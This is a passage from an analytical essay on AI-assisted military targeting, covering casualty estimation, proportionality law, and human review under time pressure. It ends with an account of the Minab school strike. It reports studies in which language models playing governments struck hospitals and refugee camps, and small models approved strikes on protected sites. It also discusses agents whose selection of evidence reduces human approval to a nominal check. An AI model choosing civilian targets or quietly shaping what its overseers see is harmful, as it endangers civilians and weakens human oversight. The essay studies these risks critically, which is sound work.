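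Suppose the command post is in the basement of the four-storey building, with 12 flats above it, three to a floor. According to the planning tables, each flat holds an estimated four people at night and an average of 1.5 by day. If a bomb that destroys the whole building would kill 60 per cent of the people in the flats, the estimate is 29 deaths at night and 11 by day. A smaller bomb with a delayed fuse might wreck only the basement and the ground floor, which would reduce the estimate to 7 deaths at night and 3 by day. The choice of weapon and hour changes the estimate almost tenfold, which is why precautions come before proportionality. If the smaller bomb would be enough and the attack can wait until morning, the attacker may not kill 29 people, even if 29 deaths would not be excessive.

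Occupancy is the figure most likely to change in a war. If displaced relatives have moved in and each flat now holds ten people, the large bomb would kill 72 at night, while an analyst using the standard table would still report 29. Software could help by counting people in drone video. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2024) describes an existing American program that estimates the number of non-combatants and predicts who lives in an area from the types of vehicles there. Such indirect estimates can fail badly in wartime. For example, a program that counted active phones would count a crowded building as empty during a power cut.

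The American instructions warn commanders not to treat the result as ground truth or as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. Similarly, *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), presents the method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

### What the estimate leaves out

The American method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and the effects of a secondary explosion if the target turns out to hold ammunition. It also requires no estimate for tank guns and many aircraft cannon.

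The casualty estimate also assumes that the target has been correctly identified, although by 2015 the US military had found that misidentified targets caused most incidents of collateral damage. If software wrongly labels a man who lives alone as a fighter, the estimate of civilian casualties from bombing his house can be zero, because he counts as the target.

The same estimate of civilian deaths can describe very different risks. "Five expected deaths" could refer to a house where five people live, or to a hall that is empty 19 nights out of 20 and holds 100 people on the other. For the hall, a check by drone camera shortly before the strike could remove most of the risk, but a commander who sees only the number 5 has no reason to ask for one.

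The largest omission is harm that occurs later or elsewhere. Bombing an electricity substation at night may kill nobody there, but people may die for weeks afterwards if the water pumps stop and the hospital's generator runs out of fuel. Under the American method, specialists assess a few such hazards, including chemical plumes and flooding, but the estimate otherwise mostly covers the weapon's direct effects. Many lawyers think proportionality covers indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, though they disagree about how remote it can be. The treaty's wording supports this view, since it refers to civilian death, injury and damage without requiring that the blast cause them directly. Indirect harm is even harder to estimate in cyber operations, because an attacker may not know what else depends on the network.

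### The reasonable commander

The treaty does not define "excessive". The best-known standard comes from a committee that in 2000 advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian injury against military advantage differently. It proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander".

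This standard is partly objective. A commander's sincere belief that an attack was proportionate is not enough if no competent commander with the same information could have shared it. Within that limit, commanders can reach different answers without breaking the law. They might reasonably disagree about killing 11 people to destroy a post that is directing tonight's offensive, but killing that many to destroy a post the enemy can replace by morning would be much harder to defend.

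The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol suggests that no military advantage can justify extensive civilian losses. Vestner reports heavy criticism of this view, including the objection that it confuses "excessive" with "extensive". The text supports the critics, because the rule compares harm with advantage and sets no absolute maximum. The US Law of War Manual says this comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, because it is often between "unlike quantities and values".

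Vestner nevertheless expects AI to make the rule more objective, because programmers need precise parameters. One group of researchers has already built a computational model of the weighing. It assigns numbers to civilian lives, injuries and property, and to military gains such as ground taken, disruption of the enemy and the safety of the attacker's own troops. It accounts for probabilities and compares the civilian harm with the military gains.

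A much simpler model shows how the result depends on the chosen weights. If each civilian life counts as 1 and the command post as 20, the daytime attack with 11 expected deaths passes and the night attack with 29 fails. If the command post counts as 30, both pass, although nothing about the building has changed. Whoever chose the weights made a value judgement, perhaps years earlier and without knowing about this building. Writing the weights down doesn't make that judgement objective, but it lets a military apply it consistently and lets lawyers inspect and challenge it, which is difficult with a commander's private reasoning.

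### Whether estimates displace judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI-based decision support may reduce proportionality to computation and push aside the legal reasoning and ethical deliberation it requires. The argument applies even to accurate software. Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a long trend towards quantifying war that also includes blast-radius calculations and numerical casualty limits. In an early example, the US military in Vietnam scored hamlets on enemy presence and government control. The scores rested on subjective reports and manipulated data, although they looked rigorous.

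A numerical estimate of civilian harm could distort a decision in several ways. People tend to stay close to the first figure they hear, which is called anchoring. An officer who starts from an estimate of 7 deaths may raise it only to 9 on learning that refugees have moved in, when 18 would be more realistic. Officers may also overlook harm that nobody has quantified, such as the loss of a neighbourhood's only clinic. And commanders who rarely have to make the judgement themselves may get worse at it, though the evidence for this comes mainly from other fields. In one medical study, doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. It is unclear how strong these effects are among trained commanders who have legal advisers.

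The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock distinguishes software that recommends a proportionality judgement from software that supplies information for a person to use in making one. Woodcock considers the first kind unfit for purpose because proportionality depends on the circumstances of the particular attack and on the value of human life, while a machine-learning system compares the case with patterns in its training data. Woodcock accepts that the second kind may be useful, but warns that unreliable, biased or opaque information can still influence the decision.

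The distinction is useful, but a screen's design can blur it. An estimate of seven deaths is information, but if the screen shows it in green because it falls below a limit, most officers will take it as a recommendation to go ahead. Woodcock's point about context is also weaker than when it was published in 2023, because language models can now take in a long description of a particular case and discuss it. The point about value is harder to rebut, because even if a model reached the same conclusion as a panel of lawyers, it could not be held accountable for the deaths as a commander must be.

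Supporters of estimation software argue that without an estimate, a commander would have to guess how many people were in the building, and that guess could be just as biased as a response to the software's figure. Software can also compare dozens of combinations of weapon, angle and time of attack. Vestner notes that it could help commanders meet their Article 57 duty to choose the least harmful of several similar targets, and Dorsey accepts that these tools can help protect civilians in some cases.

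According to an assessment quoted in Defense Daily, correcting overestimates of civilian deaths would give commanders more freedom to act, and recalibration could also fix cases where the United States systematically underestimates deaths. But recalibration requires investigating strikes afterwards and comparing the results with the forecasts, which a military cannot do unless it knows how many people it killed and which software it used.

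The two positions are largely compatible, because most of the benefits come from better forecasts and the dangers arise mostly when a forecast comes with a verdict on whether the harm is excessive, or when the commander has no time to question it. A military could keep many of the benefits by showing the commander a range of estimates for the harm, the age of the data and the types of harm nobody has counted, and by asking for a written explanation of why the military advantage justifies the harm.

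### Why a casualty ceiling is not proportionality

The US military used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" for some operations. If a strike's estimated civilian casualties exceeded this number, a more senior authority had to approve the strike, in some cases the Secretary of Defense or the President. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites reported values of 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 for Afghanistan in 2008.

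The cut-off determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. A strike expected to kill 31 civilians could still go ahead with approval, and one expected to kill 29 could still be illegal. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018, but some people who work to reduce civilian harm defend it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that without something like it, nothing forces a military to discuss what civilian casualties it will accept.

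Officers may come to treat the number as an allowance. Abraham's sources said this happened with Lavender, where the reported figure was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. A ceiling of five expected deaths would let an attacker kill five civilians to kill one sentry, which proportionality would almost certainly forbid. It would also block a strike expected to kill six civilians but stop a missile launch that would kill hundreds. And if the estimate was already four, it would give an attacker no reason to wait an hour for the street to empty.

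A ceiling of 5 expected civilian deaths per strike permits 1,500 expected deaths a day at 300 strikes a day, regardless of each target's military value. When targets took longer to find, their scarcity kept the total down. At 50 strikes a year, roughly the rate at which Kochavi said Israel used to find targets in Gaza, the same ceiling would permit at most 250 expected deaths a year. Software that finds targets faster removes that limit even if the ceiling stays the same.

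### One strike or a whole campaign

If each of the 300 strikes were proportionate on its own, the 1,500 deaths together would not obviously be unlawful. The treaty applies the test to "an attack", which suggests judging one strike at a time. But when Britain, Germany and several other states joined the Protocol, they declared that they would assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole, rather than from isolated parts of it. This makes sense for, say, an attack on all ten bridges over a river, because destroying one would leave the enemy nine others, while destroying all ten may stop an army. An attacker who counts the combined advantage must also count the civilian deaths at all ten bridges.

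It is less clear whether harm must be added up across separate attacks. In 2000 the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested in the Kupreškić case that repeated attacks, each of uncertain legality, might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. The committee on NATO's bombing, however, thought that a series of lawful attacks did not become a crime merely because there were many of them. It read the tribunal as calling for an overall comparison of civilian victims with the campaign's goals. The law of self-defence has a separate proportionality test for a state's overall use of force.

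The question matters most when civilian deaths keep adding up but further strikes bring little military advantage. The first hundred strikes on junior fighters may disrupt an armed group, while the next thousand may kill fighters it can replace within days. A strike-by-strike assessment can account for this only if somebody keeps lowering the value assigned to each new target. A system that gives every junior fighter the same value would overstate the advantage of later strikes.

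Earlier strikes affect what an attacker can reasonably expect from the next one. If strikes estimated to kill five people have repeatedly killed twelve, a commander who knows this can no longer reasonably rely on the next estimate of five. A second strike on the power grid may also do far more harm than the first if a hospital is already running on its last generator. Even a lawyer who judges each attack separately should therefore require the attacker to track the effects of earlier strikes.

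### Testing language models on targeting decisions

Language models can propose a whole course of action, not just estimate casualties. Drinkall lists several American contracts for this kind of work, including Thunderforge, a military planning and wargaming project led by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

To see which targets such models would choose, Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model played 30 games, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each game, six copies of one model acted as the governments of six invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every government could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The actions included strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian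 targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Civilian targets struck per game | Games with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 20 of 30 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 10 of 30 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 5 of 30 | 14.77 |

Only Llama and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in their average number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets, which can be lawful to attack. Six governments each chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or at most 252 actions per game, so even Llama's civilian strikes may have been only about 1.4 per cent of its choices. That is still alarming, because the menu plainly described these targets as civilian.

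Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The models chose more harmful targets as the crises went on, with the average per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The figures do not account for warnings, the time of day or the number of people present, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models. They also cover only the harm side of proportionality. Because the study assigned no military value to the targets, the strikes on civilian targets are better evidence of failures of distinction than of disproportionate harm.

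All three models are now old, and they were general-purpose products playing whole governments rather than advising an officer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 newer commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found critical gaps in their safety for military use.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing proportionality. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored how often their recommended actions complied with IHL. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92.0 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. The strongest models sometimes misjudged proportionality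 when they had to balance several military aims. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status.

The small models matter because a unit at the front may have no connection to a data centre. Compressing them to save memory made them much worse. Compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B in its most compressed form. A military that tested the full model but deployed a compressed version could therefore be relying on a result that no longer applied.

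The scoring has two weaknesses. The three language models used as judges were also among the nine being tested, and two of them had the highest scores. Li and colleagues tried to limit bias by having military lawyers write checklists for the judges to follow. For proportionality, the checklist used past cases to compare expected military advantage with expected civilian harm. A high score therefore shows that a model's advice fits the lawyers' checklist, but not who is right in a case where reasonable commanders would disagree.

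## What human approval achieves under time pressure

Armed forces usually answer worries about wrong labels and poor casualty estimates by saying that a person approves every strike. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the same statement, quoted by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, he said that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. Both claims can be true, but we can't tell from them what the person approving a strike knows or whether that person would notice a mistake.

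### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate human control usually sort systems by a person's role in the decision. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a system with a human in the loop can select targets but applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system selects and strikes without authorisation, while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it strikes without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

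The difference between a person being "in the loop" and "on the loop" matters most when the person does nothing. Suppose an operator is distracted for 30 seconds while a system is targeting a four-storey building. A system that needs the operator's approval (in the loop) will not strike in that time, but one that the operator can only veto (on the loop) may. Requiring approval is therefore the safer default, as long as the operator doesn't approve out of habit.

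A decision-support system keeps a person in the loop by definition. David Deptula, a retired general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, thinks this leaves out a second distinction, between control and judgement. Control is the power to permit or stop a strike, while judgement means working out from the circumstances whether the strike is lawful. An officer with an "approve" button has control. But if software has already turned raw data into a finished target profile, Villar argues, the officer lacks the context to judge it and adds only a "nominal input". Villar does not make this objection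 to software that gathers and displays information but leaves people to work out what is a target.

People can still properly judge a target that a machine has proposed. An officer who can open the video and intercepted messages behind the proposal, and see how old they are, can find a reason to reject it. Whether officers do so depends on the conditions they work in.

### What a reviewer needs

The officer's approval of a strike on the four-storey building is a judgement only if good evidence could have led to a refusal. The officer needs time to look at recent images, check when anyone last saw the command staff there, find out who lives upstairs and weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

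Extra time helps little without independent information. If the officer has only the entry and a summary drawn from the same data, an hour of rereading will not reveal an error in that data. A second reviewer may not help either. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, a quarter get through when their misses are independent, but half get through when both miss the same ones. Any number of people can miss an outdated record, like the one that apparently led to the Minab school strike, if they all consult the same database.

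The officer also has to understand what a score of 80 means and how the software fails, for example whether its accuracy drops in desert terrain. Access to military AI can spread much faster than training. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had over 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training, a number equal to about 2.5 per cent of the users. GenAI.mil is not the main targeting platform, and Maven's users may well get more training.

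Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. A formal right to refuse does little if refusing requires a page of justification and approving takes one click, or if commanders rate a shift by the number of targets it approves. The refusal rate is a rough check on this freedom. In the earlier hypothetical population, 26 per cent of the people on the list at the middle threshold were civilians, so careful reviewers would reject about a quarter of the entries. If they rejected one in a hundred, they would let nearly all the errors through.

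### How long reviewers might have

Reported targeting rates give a rough idea of how little time a reviewer could have. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 1,000 recommendations an hour were split evenly among 20 reviewers, about the size of the targeting cell in the army's Maven exercises, each reviewer would have 72 seconds per target.

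This illustration combines separate reports, and nobody has measured such a review time. Members of a targeting cell also do different jobs. If only four of the 20 checked whether targets were lawful, those four would have about 14 seconds per target.

Actual strikes have come more slowly. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. With 20 reviewers on duty at all times, that would allow about 29 minutes per target on the first day and between 58 and 96 minutes later. Staff had probably examined many of the fixed sites before the war, which would leave more time for the rest.

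Half an hour is long enough for a serious check, but these figures count only the targets that US forces struck. If one recommendation in ten led to a strike, the reviewers would have had less than three minutes for each recommendation on the first day. Stanley's statement does not give the number of recommendations that reviewers reject, which would settle this. It reports more than 13,000 targets struck and targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds". It also reports that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours, so "seconds" can't describe the whole process.

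The shortest reported review time is the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described for Lavender. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, it attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If so, slower reviews might have changed little, because officers would have applied the same low standard.

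A shortage of time is a much weaker excuse for a missed check when the armed force created the shortage. A crew tracking a rocket launcher may have one minute because the launcher is about to fire or move. An officer with 49 other entries waiting has one minute because the force chose to produce entries that fast and employ so few reviewers. The force could add reviewers or strike fewer targets.

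### Experiments on trusting and distrusting software

Reviewers can err through automation bias, which includes overlooking a problem because the software gave no alert, or through algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

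Their own experiment is the first to measure automation bias directly in a military group. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

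The main results come from the five easier pictures, where people could check the advice against what they saw. Counting trials in which the AI was right as well as those in which it was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

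The figures for algorithm aversion are much higher and almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They probably overstate distrust, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The analysis also seems to include trials where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, since its 516 cadet trials are close to the number expected if it covered every easy picture with AI advice. Many people who "rejected" correct advice may therefore have been right already.

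The difference in automation bias is better supported, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reviewer who relies on such a description depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it.

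The test may also understate the problem in a real targeting cell. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box first.

People did far worse when they could not check the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected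 from guessing.

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and they could think for as long as they liked, but they had nothing to check its answer against. The task was not meant to resemble real target identification, and it differed from the West Point test in many ways. Still, a reviewer who sees only a label and a score is in much the same position as these participants.

Advice can also change how people value lives. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command-and-control exercise. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the soldiers meant fewer deaths overall but sacrificed every civilian. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 30 of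 the 62 cadets changed their choice, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result is evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to other people, since the human adviser influenced the cadets just as much. It also suggests that whoever writes the recommendation can influence the proportionality judgement as well as the identification of the target.

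More accurate software won't necessarily make reviewers more alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software can still be safer overall. Suppose that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 5 per cent of all recommendations are errors that get through. If better software is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but reviewers relax and catch only a fifth of the errors, that figure falls to 1.6 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from the software, and a military that credited its reviewers for it would be badly prepared if the software failed.

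None of these experiments reproduced a long shift with a superior waiting for an answer. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about hierarchical settings with high pressure and limited time. Kahn and colleagues add that even officers with no automation bias could produce bad results if an army's procedures required them to trust the software more than its accuracy warranted.

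### When AI agents decide what the reviewer sees

The experiments gave people a finished recommendation to accept or reject. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents built on language models take over earlier decisions, and that a final check cannot make up for this. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and uses tools such as databases and sensors to carry them out. It repeats this process until its checks of the results indicate that it has met the goal.

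A case combining several of Davidovic's examples shows how much an agent can decide before a commander sees its findings. A commander tells an agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent chooses which cameras to consult and sends a drone if the picture is unclear. When radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows 38, it decides whether the readings come from one truck or two. It splits the order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. It accepts a weaker match because its memory includes an earlier case in which shade made a vehicle look a different colour. By the time the commander reads that the hostage is probably in the third truck, the agent has decided what to look for, how to interpret it and which options to present.

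People want human judgement in targeting for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. Davidovic thinks all of these reasons require at least that human judgement be part of the explanation of why one target was struck and another was not. That explanation usually lies in the evidence and how somebody read it. If an AI agent selected and read the evidence, the commander's approval was necessary for the strike but does little to explain it.

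Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

Davidovic also considers whether people could exercise judgement at some other point. On this view, testing before deployment is too remote because the agent changes its plans as its memory and circumstances change. A person also could not follow all of the agent's steps in real time, so another AI would have to supervise it. The human would then be judging whether the supervisor was working properly rather than whether the truck is a lawful target.

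An experienced officer might reply that commanders have always relied on staffs. In 2003, analysts chose which drone feeds to watch, other officers summarised what they showed, and the commander picked from the options they prepared. The old system also wasted much of people's attention. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and only 3 per cent analysing it. Software that collects the data could leave them more time to think.

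The police analogy does not answer this reply, because the person who hides the alibi is human. The analogy shows that whoever selects the evidence strongly influences the decision, whether that is a staff officer or an agent. Davidovic's case therefore depends on how the two differ. A commander can ask a staff officer why they left out a report, and a court can punish an officer who hid one. A staff of 20 also includes people with different experience, some of whom may object, while 20 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. Software can record everything it discards, which few staffs do, but the record may run to thousands of steps, and a language model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the output.

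Relying on an agent is not very different from relying on a staff if the commander can call up the discarded reports, have an independent analyst review them and hold the strike in the meantime. Without those options, Davidovic's objection is hard to answer.

It is also far from certain that the time saved would go into judgement. If Cukor's estimate applied to all 2,000 people in the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 3 per cent of their time would equal the full-time work of 60 people. A cell of 20 could supply the full-time work of at most 20, even if software did all the collecting. The comparison is rough, because many of the 2,000 surely had other jobs, but it shows how a much smaller staff could spend less total time on analysis even if each member spent more.

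It is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using language-model agents for targeting. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management system, is built around one. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Stanley reported more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and said agents there give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which an agent analysed detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

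### Measures that could improve review

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch had already warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, that militaries were rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to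 weigh civilian harm.

None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies it, so nobody who runs these reviews had to answer the criticism. In May, Stanley had told a different House panel that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to scale it to more than three million users. Stanley cited the number of targets struck and the time saved, neither of which shows whether reviewers catch errors.

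Davidovic would stop treating human approval as the central safeguard where it cannot work, because that focus distracts from other protections. These include testing people and software together, and keeping some limits in code that no language model interprets. Where approval can still work, several changes to the review process might help, although little military evidence supports any of them.

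A forced delay would stop an officer from approving a target within, say, five minutes of opening the file. The nearest evidence is civilian. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people wait for an AI's advice, request it, or give their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective ones least. Participants in the drone simulation already had unlimited time, which suggests that a delay does little if the reviewer has nothing to check. A moving target could also escape during the delay, so a force might apply it only to fixed sites such as buildings.

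Somewhat better evidence supports asking reviewers to give their own answer before they see the software's. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically and verify results independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

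The screen could also show the evidence against a target. For the four-storey building, it might show that the last intercepted message is nine days old and that a camera recorded children at the entrance on Tuesday. In the closest experiment, by Tossell and colleagues, an opposing recommendation changed the minds of nearly all the cadets who had followed the first one. This is only partly encouraging, because the cadets may have been following whichever advice came last. The researchers recommend showing competing values together. But if one model writes the cases for and against a target, both may miss the same things.

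In a random audit, a separate team would re-examine a sample of approvals using the original data. If the team checked 300 approvals and found no errors, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, that sample would be only 2.3 per cent of the total. Auditors could also insert known false targets into the queue, as airports do with fictitious weapons in X-ray images, because reviewers who rarely see an error may miss it. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. This evidence concerns visual search, and no published trial shows that audits reduce civilian deaths.

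A military could also require reviewers to record why they approved or rejected each target. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A drop-down menu with "verified" as the default would probably lose that benefit. Written reasons would also limit the pace of approvals. If each took two minutes to write, 20 reviewers could approve at most 600 targets an hour, even if they spent no time examining the evidence.

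## The Minab school strike: how one outdated record passed every check

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US targeting staff apparently believed they were attacking an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, because a military database still listed the building as one years after it had become a school. Several groups of reviewers handled the target before the launch, but none stopped the strike.

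The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said they could share only limited information. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's findings.

### A school that the database listed as a base

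The school stood on land that once belonged to the Guard base next door. Amnesty International found, in an analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times, that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Bloomberg, builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

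One American analyst did notice the changes, as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, and said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Two news organisations have reported the analyst's finding, but both rely on anonymous officials, possibly the same ones.

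Targeting staff may also have used outdated satellite images. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that the images were about seven years old and did not show the school. But the school's walls and playground were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike, so either the images were older than reported or they showed a school that nobody recognised.

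### From the record to the missiles

In late February, planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval division was high on their list. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, along with many other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing and assessing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The New Indian Express, which summarises the same investigation, reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

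The site then went through the usual reviews, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Confidence that the site was military reportedly stayed high throughout.

The officials said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

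It is less clear whether a language model played any part. Maven includes Anthropic's Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify the number. Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* reports that guided weapons struck the school directly, as well as 12 structures in the Guard compound. That makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation.

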